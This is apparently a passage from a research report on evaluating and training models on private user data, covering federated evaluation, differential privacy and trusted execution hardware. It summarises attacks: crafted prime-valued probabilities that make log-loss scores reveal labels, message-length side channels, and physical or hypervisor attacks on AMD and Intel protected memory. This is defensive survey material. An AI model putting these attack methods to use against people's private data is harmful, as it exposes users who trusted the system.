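Supporters reply that companies can offer finer choices without losing volunteers. Wildemann and Ambach gave some participants a panel that let them limit what they shared, for what purpose, where and for how long. Participants with the panel felt more in control and restricted the uses, but were no less willing to donate than those without it. However, nearly everyone in every group agreed to donate, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. People may also trust a public project more than a company.

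Default sharing reduces bias by including people who would never volunteer. A company has to choose between a representative sample and clear consent. For a test, reweighted data from 890 users who actively agreed seems preferable to data from millions who never noticed a setting.

### Breaches of the central store

A central store is also a target. In April 2026, sellers on a website owned by the Chinese company Alibaba offered data on all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers. AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026) reports that three research institutions in China had downloaded the data legitimately. According to Nature's *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026), the names had been removed, and the listings came down before anyone bought the data. The Biobank suspended access, tightened its monitoring of exports and banned the institutions.

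Such a leak exposes exact records, whereas most attacks on weights recover a few records or a blurred likeness. Supporters of opt-in samples reply that the Biobank, unlike a test sample, exists to give many researchers access. A holder can keep 20 messages from each of 890 people, give nobody a copy and delete them after the test. It could also process the messages in encrypted form, on hardware that prevents its own staff from reading them. This reply is much weaker for training, which needs more data, and for holders who keep the data for years.

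### Data about people who did not consent

If Ana volunteers her conversations, they include replies from Ben, who has not consented. According to its privacy documentation, Zed collects only from open-source projects and excludes files that usually hold passwords and keys. That suits code, but private conversations have no equivalent of an open-source licence. The holder could collect only the messages the volunteer wrote, which was one of the options on Wildemann and Ambach's panel, but Ana's own messages may still describe Ben's illness.

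Users who volunteer their data can also expose people who share nothing. Hu and Song (2024), in *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack*, point out that an attacker who knows some users' gender or age can learn how these relate to taste in films, and then infer them for users who keep them hidden. An attack that inferred gender reached an AUC of 0.817 on an ordinary federated recommender.

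The proposed remedy uses the same information for protection. Users who don't mind revealing an attribute train a filter on their own devices, and other users apply it to remove that attribute from their personal vectors. At the strongest setting, the attack inferred gender with an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing, and the recommender kept 89% of its original hit rate for the protected users. The filter works better when more people contribute. At a similar level of protection, the hit rate was 0.75 when users hid 30% of their attributes and 0.63 when everyone hid everything. Volunteers therefore expose people who decline to share, but those people also depend on them for protection.

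## Evaluating models on private data that nobody can read

Whoever holds an opt-in sample of user data can read it. Developers can instead test a model on real private data without reading it, either through federated evaluation, in which users' devices score the model, or in a trusted execution environment on a server.

### Scoring models on users' devices

Apple built a system for federated evaluation before it used the same system for federated learning. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, explain that the company wanted its speech recogniser to learn words from each user's life, such as the names in a contact list. The phone built this personal part from data that Apple could not see, so Apple had to measure its accuracy on the phone too. A test works as follows:

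1. Phones whose owners have opted in keep a random sample of interactions with a feature and delete it after a set number of days.
2. Apple publishes a task containing the candidate models or settings. Some of the phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network download it.
3. Each phone runs the candidates on its stored interactions and compares the results with the right answers.
4. The phone sends back its scores. Apple's servers strip out identifiers and combine scores from many phones, because one phone has too few examples to be reliable.

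Apple tuned its news recommendations this way, treating an article as a right answer if the user had opened or read it. The prediction loss fell by 86% in the first round of tuning and 23% in the second, but daily article views rose by almost the same amount in live tests, 1.98% and 1.87%. The phones' scores helped Apple find better settings but did not predict how much views would rise, partly because the two rounds defined a right answer differently.

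Speech is harder to score, because a phone has a recording but no correct transcript. Apple used a separate model that estimates how likely each recognised word is to be right. If these estimates average 0.88, the estimated error rate is about 12%, plus a correction for words the recogniser missed. On 3,654 recordings with human transcripts, the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the true rate was 12.0%.

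Federated evaluation can also test personal models. In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019), Wang, Mathews and colleagues at Google adapted a keyboard model to individual users on their own phones and measured there whether it worked better for them. A significant fraction of users benefited. The researchers also wanted to catch the cases where personalisation made predictions worse, which an average over all users would hide.

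### What scores reveal

A score contains far less information than a model update. Paulik and colleagues therefore encrypt model updates and add noise to them, but accept the risk of storing each phone's scores separately. However, a dishonest developer can design a model whose score reveals the answers in the test data.

Suppose Ana's phone holds three records, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the developer's model gives "yes" probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6. A common score, the log loss, is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers, with the sign reversed. Anyone who has the score can therefore work out the product of those probabilities. If the answers are yes, no and yes, the product is

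$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{5}{6} = \frac{10}{72}.$$

The developer multiplies by 72, the product of the three denominators, and gets 10. Because 2, 3 and 5 are prime, 10 can only be 2 × 5, so the first and third answers are yes.

*On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020) shows that a single score can reveal the answers for any number of records. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extends the attack to more than two possible answers, and to scores with added noise or limited precision. The attacker has to control which record gets which probability. That is hard if the records are on other people's phones, but a developer could still design a model that, for example, gives unusual probabilities only for messages about clinics.

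A simpler attack works with an ordinary model. If a developer gets the model's exact average score across 1,000 phones, and then the average across the same phones without Ana's, the developer can calculate the model's score on Ana's phone.

Hospitals have a further problem with scores that require pooled data, such as the AUC. It depends on how all the patients rank together, so the hospitals cannot just average their own AUCs. *DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) has each participant add noise to the counts used to calculate the score. In *FHAUC*, Baykara, Ünal and Akgün (2024) found that, despite the noise, the server could infer sensitive facts about each participant's data and its local AUC. DPAUC worked well on 458,407 test records, but its results became unusable on small test sets, which are common in medicine.

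Baykara and colleagues use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server do arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Each hospital runs the model on its own patients, encrypts its counts of correct and false alarms at several thresholds, and sends them to the server. The server combines the counts and returns an encrypted area under the ROC curve (AUC), which the hospitals decrypt. With 100 participants, this took 0.68 seconds and the computed AUC was 99.93% accurate. But all the hospitals share one decryption key, so a single hospital that colludes with the server can expose everyone's counts. The method also adds no noise to the AUC to protect privacy, so in a group of two, each hospital learns something about the other's patients.

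### How much noise a score needs

Differential privacy can limit what scores reveal about any one user. In Kuo, Thaker and colleagues' *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022), the server averages the accuracy on $|S|$ phones, so one phone can change the average by at most $1/|S|$. If the developer makes $M$ such measurements under a total privacy limit of $\varepsilon$, the server adds random noise to each average from a Laplace distribution with scale

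$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon\,|S|}.$$

The standard deviation of this noise is $\sqrt{2}$ times the scale. The table applies the formula with $\varepsilon = 1$.

| Phones per measurement | Noise for one measurement | Noise on each of 16 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 percentage points | 23 points |
| 1,000 | 0.14 points | 2.3 points |
| 10,000 | 0.014 points | 0.23 points |

A developer with 10,000 phones can therefore find the best of 16 models even if that model leads by only one point, but with 100 phones, noise would hide that lead.

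Kuo and colleagues confirmed this in simulations on two image and two text datasets. Without noise, about 100 participants were enough to choose good training settings. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and fewer than 1% of participants in each test, the choice was about as good as random. Tuning methods that make many quick measurements were affected most, since each measurement uses up some of the privacy limit.

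The choice of phones can matter even more than noise. When Kuo and colleagues made participants more likely to report if the model already worked well for them, tuning on CIFAR-10 sometimes picked settings with a 90% error rate, no better than guessing. Real systems risk a milder version of this bias because they test only on phones that are charging and on wi-fi. Tuning on a similar public dataset avoided both the noise and the bias, and worked about as well as tuning on participants' data without noise, but tuning on a poorly matched dataset could be worse than choosing settings at random.

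### Finding mistakes in unseen data

A bad score alone doesn't show what went wrong. When Apple estimated its speech recogniser's error rate on phones, it got 14.4% from 10,000 requests and about 13% from 100,000 or more, which was one point higher than on its central test recordings. Paulik and colleagues found that the gap arose because recordings containing only background noise had been removed from the central set. Without that set for comparison, they would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

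Developers usually find such faults by looking at examples. *FedDebug* (2023) points out that existing debugging methods need test data and correct answers, which developers of federated systems don't have. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy et al., 2019) lists six tasks that normally require looking at data, including checking a random sample, studying the model's mistakes and finding out why it fails for some group of users.

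Augenstein and colleagues propose that developers look at invented examples instead of private data. Developers train a second model on users' devices, with user-level differential privacy, to generate examples like the ones they cannot see. The researchers tested this on Stack Overflow posts by adding a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences, so that "good day" became a single unknown word. A developer would notice more unknown words but not the cause, so the researchers trained a model to spell out typical unknown words. Without the bug, its most likely words were programming terms such as "regex" and "jsfiddle". With the bug, the list began with "i have" and "i am", which points to the cause.

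This works for faults that affect many people, but the noise that hides Ana's rare words would also hide a bug that affected only a few users, so developers would still need those users to report it.

### How protected hardware works

A cloud company can normally read everything in its servers' memory. A trusted execution environment prevents this by encrypting the memory with a key that only the processor holds. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain the version that the chipmaker AMD builds into its server processors. Their company, Confidential.ai, works on this technology. The hardware provides three guarantees for a virtual machine, which is a software-defined computer running on a shared server:

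- **Confidentiality.** The server's operator sees only encrypted memory.
- **Integrity.** The processor detects attempts to change or replace the contents of that memory.
- **Attestation.** A security processor on the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code that the virtual machine started with and signs it with a key derived from the chip itself. A phone can check that the fingerprint matches a published program before it sends any data.

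The fingerprint identifies a program but does not prove that it is safe, so someone still has to read the code. Users also have to trust AMD, including the firmware in its security processor. The guarantees do not cover attacks by people with physical access to a running server, and they do not fully prevent information from leaking through side channels, such as the timing of a program's operations.

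*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how Google already uses this hardware to analyse speech transcripts from the Recorder app. Phones upload encrypted transcripts if their owners have turned on "Improve for everyone". A language model inside the hardware sorts the transcripts into topics, and Google receives only noisy totals, with $\varepsilon = 1$ for each user.

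### Google's system of October 2026

On 2 October 2026, Daly and colleagues announced that Google now also trains keyboard models this way. Their paper, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describes the process:

1. The developer writes a training or evaluation program. Google publishes it in a public log, along with the code that runs it.
2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its raw training data and attaches a list of the only programs that may read them. It then uploads the data once.
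3. A key service, which itself runs in protected hardware, holds the decryption keys. It gives them only to programs on the list, after checking their fingerprints.
4. The program decrypts the data inside the hardware and trains the model, with clipping and noise.
5. Google receives only the results that the program releases. The key service aims to withhold the keys after a time limit, such as 30 days.

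In the old system, phones computed gradients and uploaded only those, because users could not trust the server with anything more. This required phones to be available and finish the computation in each round, and it limited the size of the model. With protected hardware, a phone uploads its data once, and the server can use the data in any round. This contradicts the original idea of federated learning, because the data leave the phone. Since 2024, Google has defined federated learning by users' control over who may process their data and for what purpose, rather than by where the computation happens.

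Daly and colleagues compare the two systems on different keyboard models:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: contributions used | 8.5 million devices | 17.8 million uploads |
| Japanese model: time to gather them | 38 days, during training | About 6 days, before training |
| English model: privacy loss ($\rho$) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

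Under the old system, 35.5 million devices were available at some point while the Japanese model was training. Of these, 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. A single upload is much easier to complete. Each device also took part less often under the new system, which reduces the privacy loss. In 5,000 rounds of training the English model, each device took part at most three times, compared with eight under the old system.

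A live test of the English model, with 3.5 million devices in each group, found no significant change in typing speed or in how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions, even though the privacy guarantee was about three times as strong. By the bell-curve calculation used for the earlier keyboard models, an observer who starts from even odds could correctly guess whether a device took part at most 63% of the time, down from 71%.

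Participation is opt-out, so the high coverage is partly due to people who never changed a setting. The models are small, with at most 10 million weights so far. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the protected environment.

### Why the released weights still need noise

Protected hardware hides Ana's messages from Google, but the finished model goes to millions of other people's phones, where it could repeat what it has memorised. The design underlying the system, described in *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), therefore relies on differential privacy to protect whatever the hardware releases.

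The noise also protects against the operator, who controls which uploads go into a computation. Eichner and colleagues describe an operator who fills the rest of Ana's group with fake users whose values are all zero, so that the total equals Ana's value. Noise large enough to hide one person hides her even if everyone else is fake.

An operator could try to remove the noise by running the same round repeatedly and averaging the results. The key service prevents this by recording every release. For example, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206 can restart from the state it saved after round 200 or later, but not from an earlier one, because it would then release round 200's model again with new noise.

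### What the operator can still observe

In March 2026, Google researchers reported weaknesses in the same platform. In *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) examined what a dishonest insider could learn without decrypting anything. They studied programs that count users by group, such as by app and type of phone.

Several protected machines share the work and send each other encrypted messages, whose length an insider can see. In one example, the insider fills a machine's count with fake users from known groups and then adds Ana's data. The machine's message is 190 bytes long if she belongs to one of those groups and 217 bytes long if she belongs to a new one, because the machine has to list another group. The insider can therefore tell whether Ana's group is new, even though the published totals are differentially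 private. Memory use can leak the same fact, since a program requests more memory when its list of groups outgrows its space.

Bell-Clark and colleagues have fixed the first problem by adding random-length padding to messages. For the second, they propose making programs request memory at slightly random moments. They list four other channels as open research: the timing of messages, and the patterns in which a machine reads data, runs code and changes its memory. Their analysis does not cover model training.

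### Attacks on the hardware itself

Other researchers have broken the hardware's guarantees directly. In an attack called TEE.fail, they used physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because it does not count physical attacks among the threats the product should withstand.

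De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) then showed in *DDRop* that brief physical access to a server can be enough for an attack. They inserted a small device, built from $159 of parts, that interferes with the server's memory, and ran the rest of the attack through software. The attack undermines the protection on Intel and AMD machines, and can also forge an attestation on Intel machines. One of the researchers works at Google.

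Two attacks announced in November 2026 need no such device in the memory, but the attacker must control the software that manages the server's virtual machines. *Mior* (2026), from a team at ETH Zurich, can read and change the protected memory of AMD machines and forge their attestations. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior also requires control of the server's start-up firmware, and the team tested it on one recent processor. *SKYFALL*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, can read secrets from a protected machine. AMD has released or scheduled fixes for both.

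Attestation is also weak if it proves which software is running but not which machine the user is talking to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can let a phone check a genuine machine and then divert the phone's data to a compromised one. The flaw affects a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp. Google's phones encrypt their uploads with a key from the key service, so the same attack may not work on them.

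Most outsiders could not carry out any of these attacks, but a company running its own servers has the physical access and control of the software that the attacks require. The hardware is supposed to protect users from that company. In 2024, Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from consideration because they require "a very high degree of sophistication". That reason is harder to accept now that DDRop's designs are public and its parts are cheap.

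A failure would also harm users more than before. An attacker who breaks secure aggregation sees model updates and still has to reconstruct data from them, but one who forges an attestation could cause a key service to release the keys to millions of people's raw messages. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining the hardware with cryptography that splits the secrets between several parties, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) instead keeps the protected part of the server small and has some users' devices check proofs of what the server did.

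### Testing another person's model

Suppose Ben offers Ana his keyboard adapter because they do similar work. She wants to know whether it predicts her words better than the base model. Ben does not want to give her the weights before she decides, and Ana does not want to send him her messages. Federated evaluation does not help, because it would put Ben's weights on Ana's phone. Baykara and colleagues' encryption does not help either, because it hides the counts but requires every participant to run the model.

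Protected hardware could do it in three steps:

1. Ana's phone encrypts some of her recent messages and Ben's phone encrypts his adapter. Both allow only one published program to read them.
2. Inside the hardware, the program predicts the words in Ana's messages with and without the adapter.
3. It tells Ana only whether the adapter was better by at least two percentage points, then deletes everything.

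The test would need little text. If the two versions differ on 10% of words, about 960 independent predictions are enough to measure the gap to within two percentage points. That would take at least 100 ten-word messages.

Even a yes-or-no answer can leak information about Ben's messages. Ana could submit invented messages about clinics, and a "yes" would suggest that Ben writes about clinics too. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but repeated tests can reveal more. To reduce the leakage, the program could limit the number of tests and sometimes deliberately give the wrong answer. With $\varepsilon = 3$ per test, it would answer correctly about 95% of the time. The limit would have to apply to all users combined, because otherwise Ana's friends could run tests for her.

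None of the systems described here tests models on private data that nobody can read, but Google has most of the parts. Lagzdin and Ramage explain how a language model inside the hardware could grade the summaries that Recorder produces on people's phones, giving developers noisy totals. This would test one shared model on many users' data. Daly and colleagues' system can run any published Python program, and they list running models on users' data as a possible later use. The system would need two changes to work for Ana and Ben. It can load extra files while a program runs but does not encrypt them, so Ben would have to upload his adapter encrypted, as Ana does with her messages. It would also need a different privacy guarantee, because Google's existing guarantees depend on adding up many people's data, and this test would involve only two people.

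The test also protects Ben's weights only until Ana starts using the adapter. She would then need either the weights or a service that runs the adapter inside the hardware. She could send that service any prompt, and Rane's classifier recognised most medical adapters from their answers to neutral prompts alone.
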